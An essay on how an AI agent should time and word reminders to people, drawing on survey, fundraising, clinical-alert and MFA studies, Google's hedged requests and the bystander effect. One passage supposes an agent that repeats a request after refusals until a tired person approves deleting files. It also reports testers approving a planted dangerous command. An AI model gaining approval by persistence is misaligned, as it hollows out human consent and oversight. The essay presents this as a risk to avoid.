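When a packet collides on Ethernet, it is lost, and the data can arrive only if the station sends it again. An unread message, however, stays in the inbox, and the person can still answer it tomorrow without any further action by the agent. Sending a second copy only makes the question more prominent by moving it back to the top of the list.

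This weakens the case for resending, since the agent loses much less by staying quiet than a station would. The benefit of the added prominence has to be measured, and researchers have tested reminders on doctors, donors and users of online services.

Ethernet stations abandon colliding packets after a few bits and nothing remains of them, but reminders sent to a person pile up. Someone returning from a three-hour meeting may find five copies of the same question. The agent can avoid this by replacing the earlier notification with the new one, so that the person sees a single question with its original date.

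Some messages get lost, for example in a spam filter or because the agent has an old address. Another copy sent the same way will probably be lost too, however long the agent waits before resending, so the agent needs a different channel.

### How doubling limits reminders

Doubling the wait is still useful with a single person because it keeps the number of reminders low. For example, an agent that waits 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours between messages sends four reminders in the 15 hours after its question.

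| Reminder | Hours since the previous message | Hours since the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 |

On the doubling schedule, the person gets four reminders in 15 hours, compared with 15 from an agent that sends one every hour. The number of reminders sent by hour T is log₂(T + 1), rounded down. After a week of silence, the total is seven, compared with 168 on the hourly schedule.

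The drawback is a longer wait for the next reminder if the person was away. Someone who returns after eight hours gets the next reminder seven hours later, instead of within an hour on an hourly schedule. If the person returns after t hours, the next reminder comes before hour 2t + 1. The wait can be about as long as the absence, but the original question is in the inbox throughout. If the agent asked at 9 a.m. and counted every hour, the fourth reminder would arrive at midnight. If it counted only working hours, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., that reminder would arrive at 4 p.m. on the second day.

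This schedule limits reminders per question, not per person. Similarly, an Ethernet station starts every new packet with the shortest wait, however many collisions the last one had. If an agent asks a person ten questions at nine o'clock and follows the schedule separately for each, the person gets 40 reminders, compared with four if each reminder lists all the open questions.

Doubling the wait between reminders doesn't limit how many the agent sends. With the wait capped at one day, it would eventually send one every day. The agent therefore needs a maximum number of reminders, as Ethernet has a maximum number of transmission attempts. When it reaches that number, it has to switch to another timeout action, such as asking a colleague.

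## Repeated reminders to doctors, donors and users

A reminder can make a person more likely to answer, but it can also change which answer they give and make them pay less attention to later requests. Repeating an idempotent request to a server only makes an answer more likely. Studies of surveys, fundraising, medical alerts and permission prompts show how much people differ from servers in this respect.

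### More answers

The evidence that reminders work is strongest for surveys. In *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023) pooled 24 randomised trials of follow-up contact for postal questionnaires, with 53,555 people. Follow-up multiplied the odds of a response (people who respond divided by people who don't) by 1.33 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.49). If 40% would have responded anyway, that raises the response rate to 47%. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that some trials with disappointing outcomes are missing.

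Reminders sent through another channel may have a larger effect. Telephone reminders multiplied the odds of a response by 1.96, and electronic reminders about a paper questionnaire multiplied them by 1.60. These would raise a 40% response rate to 57% and 52%, respectively. The confidence intervals are wide (1.03 to 3.74 for the telephone), so this is weak evidence that changing the channel helps.

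Further reminders bring in fewer and fewer answers. *A decade of nudging* (Damgaard, 2020) describes how the Smithsonian Institution sent its members up to eight rounds of reminders to renew their membership. In the first round 23.2% renewed, and the rate was much lower in later rounds. Members who had paid higher fees the year before tended to renew in the first three rounds, so the later reminders went mostly to people who were reluctant to renew. The same will happen to an agent that keeps sending reminders, because people who merely forgot will answer early, and those still silent will increasingly be people who have decided not to answer.

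### Donations gained and subscribers lost

Unlike the survey trials, which counted responses, *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) also measured how reminders affected people's willingness to hear from the sender again. In May 2013 DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, emailed 17,391 past donors and asked them to donate within ten days. For each person who did, an anonymous donor would add 10 kroner, or about $1.80. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to get a reminder a week later, unless they had already donated or unsubscribed. The reminder contained no new information.

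| | No reminder | One reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Donated | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The group that got the reminder had 16 more donors and 132 more people who unsubscribed, or about eight for every extra donor. The rise in donations could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but the rise in unsubscriptions is clear. Unsubscriptions rose partly because a second email gives people a second chance to unsubscribe. These emails were also among the first the charity had sent to this list, and people who disliked them may have left at once. In a second experiment two years later, only 0.38% unsubscribed after an email.

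Almost all donations came on the day of an email or the day after. Nobody in the group without a reminder gave around the time the other group received one. A longer timeout would therefore have gained the charity almost nothing, because people who had not given within two days had decided against it or forgotten.

The second experiment tested whether people unsubscribe because of the emails they expect to get in future. In July 2015 the charity sent about 43,500 people a request that mentioned its usual schedule of one email a month. A third of them also read that they would get only one email in the next three months. That promise reduced unsubscriptions to 44 people, from 71 in the group that read only about the usual schedule, and made no difference to donations. When everyone got another email about a month later, 90 people in the group with the promise unsubscribed, compared with 70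 in the other. The totals over the two emails were 134 and 141, so the promise may mostly have delayed the unsubscriptions.

### The cost of an email

Damgaard and Gravert used the second experiment to put a price on the annoyance. In their model, each email takes some of the recipient's time and may make them feel guilty, but it can also prompt a gift that they are glad to make. People unsubscribe when they expect the annoyance of future emails to outweigh the value of being prompted. Damgaard and Gravert used 54 months of donation records to estimate how much people valued giving. They then looked for the annoyance cost at which the model reproduced the actual unsubscription rate of 0.5%.

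The result was 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per email, or about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that everyone finds an email equally annoying and plans a year ahead, and it is based on the decisions of about 60 people who unsubscribed.

In an average month 1.53% of the people gave, and the model valued their satisfaction at 722.69 kroner each after subtracting the annoyance. Everyone else only had the annoyance. The average effect of an email on a recipient was therefore

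0.0153 × 722.69 − 0.9847 × 12.95 = −1.69 kroner

An email immediately raised 1.38 kroner per recipient for the charity, but one recipient in 200 unsubscribed. The researchers estimated that each person who unsubscribed gave 0.62 kroner a month less for the rest of their life. If the charity discounts future income at 10% a year, that loss is worth about 77 kroner today per person who unsubscribed, or 0.38 kroner per recipient. The net gain is then 1 krone per recipient. At a discount rate of 2%, the lost future donations count for more, and the net gain shrinks to 0.25 kroner.

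The journal version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018), *The hidden costs of nudging*, has different totals, which Damgaard later summarised.

| Kroner per recipient | 2016 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on recipients | −1.69 | 1.50 |
| Raised at once for the charity | 1.38 | 3.07 |
| Charity's net result at a 10% discount rate | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Charity's net result at a 2% discount rate | 0.25 | −2.19 |

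The annoyance cost is the same in both versions, but the average effect on recipients changes from a loss to a gain, and the charity's gain becomes a loss if it discounts the future at only 2%. The estimated fall in later donations was not statistically significant in the 2016 version. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether the emails were worth sending. It does show that a sender has to count both annoyance and lost later donations, and that a charity counting only that week's donations would overstate the benefit.

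An agent's reminder may benefit its recipient more than the charity's did, since the agent's question usually concerns the recipient's own work. A person who wants the old customer files dealt with gains from being reminded, whereas about 98% of the charity's recipients gave nothing in a typical month. But staff can't easily unsubscribe from an agent that their company requires them to use. If the reminders annoy them, they may mute notifications or answer carelessly instead, which is harder to count than unsubscribes.

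### Doctors who see the same alert again

Doctors are in that position with the alerts in their patients' electronic records. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Their data covered January 2010 to June 2013 and included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians overrode more than 99% of the drug warnings.

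The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug warnings. The researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits a year, and the complexity of the work by the number of alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had.

Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely in relative terms to accept any given reminder (14% rather than 20%, for example). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, but these were yearly totals, which can't show whether a doctor was rushed at a particular visit.

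If the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, sending more could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With four reminders and a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56. But the confidence interval for the 30% drop runs from 18% to 40%, and with an 18% drop the fourth reminder would still raise the total slightly.

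The study can't establish that cause, because it observed clinicians and did not assign them different numbers of alerts. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the standard advice was less suitable. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients also explains why clinicians who got one more drug warning per visit were 91% more likely to accept reminders. Overrides may also cause repeated reminders, because the system may show a reminder again at a later visit if the patient still lacks the vaccination.

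A lower acceptance rate also doesn't prove that care got worse. Nobody reviewed the 1.6 million alerts to see which ones the clinicians should have followed, and a doctor often has information about the patient that the software lacks.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians tire of a particular reminder over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders they followed, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. By then many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results suggest that acceptance depends more on the number of alerts and the share of repeats than on how long an alert has been in use.

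### Approval without a decision

A reminder can also get an answer the person would not have given to a single request. Some online services ask users to confirm a login by tapping a prompt on their phone, and repeated prompts have led people to approve logins they had not started. In *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations still using such prompts require the user to enter a number from the login screen. This ties the approval to a login the user can see. The agency treats it as a stopgap until organisations can adopt stronger methods.

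Coding agents ask for approval far more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company considers this a sign that many people click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the commands are probably harmless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, someone who checks every command and never makes a mistake approves 99% of them, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A better test of attention is how often people approve the dangerous commands.

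Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so many of them refuse when they have something to judge. The comparison is imperfect, since a user can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

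This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and the company was promoting a product that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the fall from 17% to 5% doesn't show that attention wears off, because testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. The prompts were also about different commands, so the experiment is more relevant to how one request affects attention to the next than to repeats of the same question.

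Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched the permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Like unsubscribing from the charity's emails, this stops the routine messages along with any the user would have wanted to see.

The doctors overrode most alerts and the testers approved most commands, and in both cases that answer let the visit or the task continue. The design of a request therefore influences which way people err when they stop paying attention. If the agent asks whether it may delete the old customer files, and tapping "yes" is the quickest way to end the reminders, a tired person is likely to do so.

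The risk is greatest if the agent asks again after a refusal. In Ancker and colleagues' data, when a clinician had overridden a reminder, later repeats for the same patient still had a 12% chance of acceptance. Some of those changes of mind were probably sensible, because the patient's condition or the purpose of the visit had changed. But if an agent had the same 12% chance each time it asked again about the files, regardless of the earlier answers, the chance of at least one "yes" after five repeats would be about 47%. In practice the chance varies between people, and some will never agree, but an agent that treats a refusal as a failed attempt and any approval as final will get some approvals by persistence alone.

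The agent should therefore send reminders only about questions that are still open, and treat "no" as an answer. It should ask again after a refusal only if something relevant has changed, and it should say what changed.

### What a reminder should add

A reminder can be useful without new information if the person missed or forgot the first message. But the agent usually can't tell whether that happened, and DanChurchAid lost about eight subscribers for each donor it gained when it sent a reminder that added nothing new. New information gives someone who read the first message a reason to look again.

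A follow-up could ask a shorter question. In the trials that Edwards and colleagues pooled, shortening an electronic questionnaire multiplied the odds of a response by 1.51, though the results varied a great deal between trials. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, describes a study that posted a shortened questionnaire to people who had been asked to fill in a longer one online. This raised the overall response by 10 percentage points, but the study changed both the length and the channel, so either could explain the gain. An agent can shorten a question most safely by asking for a smaller decision. Leaving out facts that the person needs would also shorten the message, but it would make the approval less meaningful.

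The reminder can also give a deadline, or a new one if circumstances have changed. Stating a deadline multiplied the odds of a response to electronic questionnaires by 1.18. Damgaard reports a fundraising experiment with 53,289 people in which shorter deadlines had no significant effect on the response rate, but people who gave under a short deadline gave considerably less. She suggests that the added pressure may be the reason. An agent should therefore pass on a real deadline because the person needs to know it, but should not invent one to get a faster answer.

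In the qualitative study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. An agent can hold a reminder until the person returns to the project it concerns. The reminder may then arrive later than a backoff schedule would send it, but the person is more likely to have the relevant facts in mind.

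If the action can't be undone, the approval should also require a step the person can't complete by habit, as with the number on the login screen. For example, the person could select the folders to delete, with none selected in advance. This takes more effort than tapping "yes", so an agent that required it for every small action would soon recreate the same problem.

Suppose the agent's first message about the old customer files listed forty folders with the age and size of each. A useful reminder might say that the disk will be full on Friday and that deleting the three largest folders would free enough space. It would let the person select any of the three, and add that the agent will leave all forty in place if it gets no answer.

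## Hedged and tied requests at Google

TCP and Ethernet resend a message to the same recipient. A program waiting for a slow server can often send its request to another, because large online services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, on separate machines. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Google engineers Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, explained how the company used replicas to speed up its slowest replies.

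Dean and Barroso thought it impractical to remove every cause of slow replies. Programs that share a machine compete for its processor and disk, maintenance jobs interrupt other work, and reads from a solid-state drive can take 100 times as long while the drive clears out old data. Many of these delays affect one machine briefly, so another can probably answer sooner.

### How rare delays become common

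In a large search service, one root server passes each query to many leaf servers, which each search a part of the data. The root then merges their replies, so it has to wait for the slowest leaf. Suppose that every server takes more than a second for 1% of its replies, and that the servers are slow independently of one another. All n servers reply within a second with probability 0.99^n, so the probability that at least one of them is late is

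1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of each server's replies are slow, taking more than a second, then a request that needs replies from ten servers is slow about 10% of the time, and one that needs 100 servers is slow 63% of the time. Even if only one reply in 10,000 is slow, a request that needs 2,000 servers is slow 18% of the time.

Dean and Barroso measured the effect in a real Google service of this kind.

| Time until a reply from (milliseconds) | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
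|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf server chosen at random | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% of the leaf servers | 12 | 32 | 70 |
| All leaf servers | 40 | 87 | 140 |

At the 99th percentile, the root spends half of the 140 milliseconds waiting for the slowest 5% of the servers. Google's search systems therefore sometimes answer without the last few replies. The chance that a particular leaf server has the best result for a query is less than one in 1,000, so the user rarely loses much. Proceeding after a timeout is reasonable here because the missing reply would have added a little information, not given permission.

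### Hedged requests

To hedge a request, a program first sends it to the server it expects to be the best choice. If no reply comes within a short delay, the program sends a second copy to another replica. When either server replies, the program cancels the other copy. The original request stays open during this time, so the program can still use a reply that was about to arrive, which it would lose if it timed out and started again elsewhere.

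The extra load depends on how long the program waits before sending a second copy of a request. Sending both copies at once would double the number of requests. If the program waits for the 95th-percentile latency, 95% of requests already have their replies, so it sends a second copy of only the other 5%, and the load rises by about 5%. If the 95th percentile is 10 milliseconds, the second copy has a 95% chance of getting a reply within another 10 milliseconds, so a request that would have taken one second usually takes less than 20 milliseconds.

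Google tested hedging on BigTable, its database for very large tables. The test program read the values of 1,000 keys from a table distributed across 100 servers, and sent a second copy of any request still waiting after 10 milliseconds. The 99.9th-percentile latency for getting all 1,000 values fell from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while the number of requests rose by only 2%. Dean and Barroso give only this one percentile, and don't report how much faster a typical lookup became.

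### Tied requests

Waiting before sending a copy limits the extra load, but only the slowest requests benefit. Tied requests can help the others too. The client sends two copies of a request to different servers almost together, and the server that starts first cancels the other copy. This works well if most of the variation in latency comes from queues, as in many services where the time to finish a request is fairly predictable once a server has started on it.

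Suppose that a client wants to read a block of data that servers A and B both hold.

1. The client sends the request to A, with a note that B will also get a copy.
2. About a millisecond later, it sends the copy to B, with a note that A has one too.
3. Both copies wait in their queues. B reaches its copy first, sends A a cancellation message and starts to read the data.
4. A removes its copy from the queue, or moves it far down.
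5. B sends the data to the client.

The short pause before the client contacts B matters when both queues are empty. Without it, both servers would start the same work while their cancellation messages were still on the way. Dean and Barroso suggest a pause of twice the average time a message takes to cross the network.

Google tested tied requests on small disk reads in its file system, which kept three replicas of each piece of data. One test ran on a mostly idle cluster of servers, and the other on a cluster where a large sorting job was using the same disks.

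| Latency (milliseconds) | Idle, single request | Idle, tied | Sorting job, single request | Sorting job, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 19 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| 90th percentile | 38 | 29 | 56 | 38 |
| 99th percentile | 67 | 42 | 108 | 67 |
| 99.9th percentile | 98 | 61 | 159 | 108 |

Tied requests reduced 99.9th-percentile latency by 38% on the idle cluster and by 32% on the busy one. The extra reads added less than 1% to disk use in both tests, so the cancellations prevented nearly all of the duplicate work. At the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, the busy cluster with tied requests had the same latency as the idle cluster without them.

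A client could instead check both servers' queue lengths and choose the server with the shorter queue. Dean and Barroso found this less effective because the queues can change before the request arrives, their length is only a rough guide to the wait, and many clients may choose the same server at once.

### Canary requests

An unusual query sent to many servers may trigger untested code and crash them all. Hedging would make this worse, since a client that got no reply from a crashed server would send the same query to another.

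To prevent this, some of Google's search systems first send a query to only one or two leaf servers. Engineers call this a canary request. If a reply comes within a reasonable time, the root sends the query to the remaining thousands of servers. If a server crashes or hangs on the canary request, the root marks the query as possibly dangerous and doesn't send it to the others.

The canary adds little delay, because the root waits for only one server. In the service measured above, the median time for a single leaf to reply was 1 millisecond, compared with 40 for all the leaves to reply. Google used canaries for every query in its large search systems. The timeout action is to cancel, because getting no reply to the canary is a reason not to send the query to the other servers.

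### When to send the second copy

Hedging after a fixed delay works poorly when the program can send only a few copies. If an engineer wants to reduce the 95th-percentile latency but can add at most 5% more requests, the delay must be long enough that only 5% of requests are still outstanding. That delay is the 95th-percentile latency itself, so the copies are sent too late to reduce it.

Kaler, He and Elnikety (2017), in *Optimal Reissue Policies for Reducing Tail Latency*, solve this by sending copies earlier, but only for some of the slow requests. After a delay d, the program sends a copy of each outstanding request with probability q. Let X be the latency of the original request and Y that of the copy. If the two are independent, the probability of having a reply by time t is

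P(X ≤ t) + q · P(X > t) · P(Y ≤ t − d)

and the share of requests that get a copy is q · P(X > d).

For example, suppose that 90% of replies come within 10 milliseconds, 92% within 20 and 95% within 50. The program waits 10 milliseconds, when 10% of the requests are outstanding, and sends a copy of each with probability 1/2. This adds 5% more requests. The probability of a reply within 20 milliseconds is then

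0.92 + 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.956

so the 95th percentile falls from 50 milliseconds to less than 20.

Kaler and colleagues also proved that sending more copies at other times gives no better result for the same number of extra requests. The proof assumes that latencies are independent and ignores the load the copies add, but their method for choosing d and q can account for correlated latencies and the added load. It uses records of past latencies and adjusts the delay as the copies change the queues.

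They tested the method on ten servers running Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Without copies, the 99th-percentile latency was 900 milliseconds. With 2% more requests, a fixed delay reduced it to 820 milliseconds and the random method reduced it to 405. With 5% more, the best value of q was 1, which makes the two methods the same. On Lucene, a text search engine, the best results were 346 milliseconds with a fixed delay and 339 with the random method, down from 433. Random selection helps most when the program can send very few copies.

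### Delays that affect both copies

Two servers that are each slow 1% of the time are both slow only 0.01% of the time if their delays are independent, so sending a copy of a request to each avoids 99% of the slow replies. If half of each server's slowness comes from a shared cause, such as a fault in a network switch that connects them, both are slow about 0.5% of the time, and the second copy avoids only about half of the slow replies.

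The difference grows when a request needs many servers. If delays are independent, sending each of a search's 100 parts to two replicas would reduce the share of late searches from 63% to about 1%. If half of the slowness affects both replicas of a part at once, about 40% of searches would still be late.

Dean and Barroso point out that a service can benefit from running maintenance on all machines at once, in a short burst. If each machine did its maintenance at a different time, a few would always be slow and hold up nearly every search. With synchronised maintenance, only the searches during the burst are slow, although sending a second copy of a request can't help those.

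*Measuring and Optimizing Tail Latency*, a presentation by McKinley, Yang and colleagues on the slowest requests in search services, separates three causes of delay. Noise comes from imperfections in the network or the operating system. Long requests need more work. Overload occurs when requests arrive faster than the servers can handle them and have to queue. The presentation recommends sending a second copy of a request only when noise causes the delay. A long request takes as long on another server, so it needs a faster processor or several processors working on it at once. In an overload, the second copy joins another long queue and makes it longer.

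The Redis test shows why it matters which of these causes is responsible. More than 98% of the queries needed less than 10 milliseconds of work, but about 20 out of 40,000 needed more than 150, because they compared two exceptionally large sets of numbers. The server worked through its clients' queries in rounds, so one long query held up all the others. A second copy sent to another server could let a short query avoid the queue, but it couldn't shorten a long query. For a waiting request, a temporary queue at one server is therefore like noise, as long as other servers have spare capacity.

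### How much load is too much

Every copy of a request that a server works on takes time from other requests. In *Low Latency via Redundancy*, Vulimiri, Godfrey and colleagues (2013) calculated the load at which this lost time outweighs the benefit if clients send every request twice and never cancel the slower copy.

Let ρ be the load before duplication, as a share of capacity, and measure time in units of the average time a server needs for one request. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and the work times follow an exponential distribution. The average latency with single requests is

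1 / (1 − ρ)

Duplication doubles the load to 2ρ, but the client needs only the faster of two replies, which takes half as long on average. The average latency is then

1 / (2 · (1 − 2ρ))

| Load before duplication | Average latency, single requests | Average latency, two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 33.3% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 2.50 |

The threshold is therefore one third of capacity, but it changes with how much the work times vary. If every request needs the same amount of work, the threshold in simulations is about 26%, and Vulimiri and colleagues conjecture that it can't be lower. With extremely variable work times, it approaches the upper limit of 50%, because duplicating every request at that load uses all of the capacity.

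Their tests on real systems mostly agreed with the model. On web servers that read small files from disk, duplication reduced average latency at loads up to 30%. At 20% load, the 99th percentile fell from 150 milliseconds to 75. But duplication slowed memcached, which keeps data in memory, at every load from 10% to 90%. A memcached server needed only 0.18 milliseconds per request on average, and handling the extra copy took the client at least 0.016 milliseconds, or 9% of that time. The server's time per request also varied little, so a second copy had little to gain.

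These thresholds apply to duplicating every request, but hedging only the slow ones can work at higher loads. Kaler and colleagues ran Redis at 60% of capacity, so sending every request twice would have required 120%. Sending 3% more requests reduced 99th-percentile latency from 1,750 milliseconds to 1,000.

### Hedged calls to language models

Companies that build AI agents use the same technique to get faster replies from language models. HOAi, whose voice agent answers phone calls, sends each model request twice. According to HOAi's *a simple fix for llm tail latency*, most replies take less than 1.5 seconds, but a few take 10 to 20 seconds. If 1% of replies are that slow, a conversation with 25 replies has a 22% chance of at least one long silence. The calculation is the same as for the search servers, except that the requests come one after another.

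OpenAI's priority service costs twice the normal price, the same as two normal requests. HOAi repeated 50 real requests with both options.

| Time to the complete reply (seconds) | Priority service | Two normal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 95th percentile | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Slowest | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Fifty requests are too few for a reliable estimate of the tail, since the slowest time depends on a single request. HOAi also gives no results for a normal request sent without a second copy, so the test compares two ways of spending the same amount but doesn't show how much the second copy contributed.

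HOAi's *improving tail latency in parallel llm calls* describes the fan-out problem in a document search, where a model checks groups of five pages in parallel. In one slow search, most of the 21 groups took between two and seven seconds but one took 79, and the search had to wait for it. The company now sends two requests for each group and stops the slower one. It has not yet published latencies for the new system.

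### What hedging needs

Hedging works if the answers are interchangeable, cancelling is cheap, the recipients have spare capacity and their delays are largely independent.

Interchangeable answers are easiest to get when programs mostly read data. Dean and Barroso's example is a spelling corrector that loads new data once a day, so any replica can answer. But if the web shop sent an order to two databases at once, it might record two orders. Language models can reply differently to identical requests, so taking the first reply also tends to favour shorter ones. *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) does this deliberately by running four copies of a reasoning model and keeping the answer that finishes first. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the first answer from the model R1-Distill-Qwen was right 80.0% of the time and the last 60.6%. On another set,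 the first was right 46.7% of the time and the last 60.0%. That second set was small, but the results show that choosing the fastest reply can make answers better or worse.

Cancelling duplicates quickly limits the wasted work. *When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (2013) proves that if servers can drop the remaining copies instantly, duplication reduces average latency when work times follow an exponential distribution, and for some more variable distributions. With exponential work times, two servers working on the same request finish in half the time on average, so together they use no more server time than one would. If cancelling takes time, it is best to send no duplicates at high load. Some language model services keep working after a client stops waiting. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the client-facing part of a service has sometimes returned a timeout error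 while the machines behind it finished the call. Cancelling may also fail to save money. HOAi estimates that checking the pages in an average search now costs between 6.0 and 6.7 cents, depending on how much the provider charges for the stopped request.

Servers need spare capacity for any work that the program doesn't cancel in time. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) examines a related method, in which a search agent sends extra model requests to guess its next step in advance. When many requests ran at the same time, the extra ones slowed the model's output by up to about 20%, which could outweigh the time they saved. Servers can reduce this harm by working on copies only when they have nothing else to do. In *Reducing Tail Latency via Safe and Simple Duplication*, Bashir, Faisal and colleagues (2019) give copies low priority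 and remove those that are no longer useful. Retries also add load when servers can least handle it, so a program should count them together with its hedged requests.

The delays need only be partly independent for hedging to help. Vulimiri and colleagues cite measurements of data packets sent twice in quick succession over the same Internet path. The network lost a single packet 0.48% of the time and both copies 0.07% of the time. If the losses had been independent, it would have lost both only about 0.002% of the time, so the shared path made a double loss about 30 times as likely. Sending two copies still reduced the loss rate to about a seventh. Before relying on hedging, an engineer can compare how often one reply is slow with how often both are. The same comparison would be just as useful for requests to two colleagues, who might be in the same meeting.

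## One request sent to several people

A hedged request works because a server handles its copy whether or not another server has one. But a person who sees four other names on an email may leave the reply to them. People feel less obliged to act when more people could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They call the resulting drop in each person's willingness to help the bystander effect. So if an agent asks two colleagues at once for permission to delete the old customer files, each may be less likely to answer.

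### Emails to one person or to several

In an interview with Swearingen (2004), the researcher Greg Barron recalled that he once needed an address and knew two people who might have it. Sending one email to both would have been easiest, but he and his colleague Eldad Yechiam suspected that separate emails would work better, because each recipient of a shared email might assume that the other would reply.

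Barron and Yechiam (2002) tested this at the Technion, a university in Israel. Posing as a student, they emailed 240 people there to ask whether the university had a biology faculty. Each person received the message either alone or with four other recipients, according to The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002). The blog HashOut (2007) reports that 64% of the lone recipients replied, compared with 50% of those in groups, and that lone recipients were twice as likely to send a "very helpful" reply.

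Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, varied the apparent number of recipients. They emailed 400 graduate students in the name of a fellow student who couldn't find the web address of the university library. The header showed the recipient's name alone or with 1, 14 or 49 made-up others. The text repeated the number, for example by asking whether "one of the 50 of you" would mind helping. The researchers assigned 100 students at random to each version and counted the replies over two weeks.

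| Other recipients shown | Share who replied |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 14 | 14% |
| 49 | 14% |

The drop from few recipients to many is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 38% and 33% could easily be chance, though with only 100 students in each group the true gap could also be nearly 20 points. Going from 15 recipients to 50 made no further difference. Blair and colleagues suggest that these two lists may have looked alike, since many email programs showed only the first 10 to 15 names. Unlike at the Technion, the students who replied were about equally helpful whatever the length of the list.

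In both experiments the request came from a stranger and one reply was enough. Group size seems to matter less when the sender wants an answer from everyone. Lewis and colleagues (2004) asked people in groups of the same four sizes to fill in an online questionnaire, and found no significant difference in response. Blair and colleagues point out that even a lone recipient of a survey probably assumes that many others got it.

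A workplace experiment also found no effect. In *Factors Affecting Email Response Rates in a Corporate Environment*, LaMastro and McFarland (2011) emailed a survey about computer support to 96 employees of a manufacturing company. They got replies from 26 of the 32 employees who received it alone, 22 of the 32 in groups of four, and 26 of the 32 in groups of eight. The sender worked in the IT department, and LaMastro and McFarland suggest that employees may have replied because they might need the sender's help later. An agent's colleagues are more like these employees than like students who hear from a stranger. But the sample was too small to rule out a drop as large as the one at the Technion, and the three versions went out in different weeks. The request was also a survey, so the experiment is weak evidence about questions that need only one answer.

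### Asking by name in a chat room

Markey (2000) studied requests for help in 400 online chat rooms. As Blair and colleagues describe the study, an assistant logged on to the rooms over 30 days, recorded how many others were there (between 2 and 19), and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive in rooms with more people when the assistant asked the whole room, but that relationship almost disappeared when the assistant asked one person by name.

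This is a more serious warning for an agent than the email results, because Markey timed the first help from anyone. Larger rooms took longer to help, even though more people could have answered. However, Markey didn't assign the rooms their sizes, and larger rooms may have differed in other ways. More people usually write more messages, which can push a question off the screen before anyone reads it. Naming someone would help with that too, since people tend to notice their own names. The study therefore supports asking by name, but it can't show whether this works by giving someone responsibility or by getting their attention.

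### When two people are worse than one

An agent that needs one answer doesn't mind if each person becomes less likely to reply, as long as somebody does. Suppose that a lone recipient answers within the hour 60% of the time. If two people each answered at that rate, independently of each other, the agent would get at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.40² = 0.84

But if sharing the request cuts each person's rate to 35%, the probability is only

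1 − 0.65² = 0.58

which is slightly worse than asking one person, and the agent has interrupted two.

In general, let p be the chance that a lone recipient answers and r the chance that each of n people answers a shared request. Sharing makes an answer more likely if

r > 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

With p = 60%, the break-even rate per person falls from about 37% for two people to 26% for three and 17% for five.

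The same formula shows how the email experiments compare with their break-even rates. The last column is an estimate that assumes independent replies.

| Experiment | Lone recipient replies | Each group member replies | Break-even | At least one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, 2 recipients | 38% | 33% | 21% | 55% |
| Blair and colleagues, 15 recipients | 38% | 14% | 3% | 90% |
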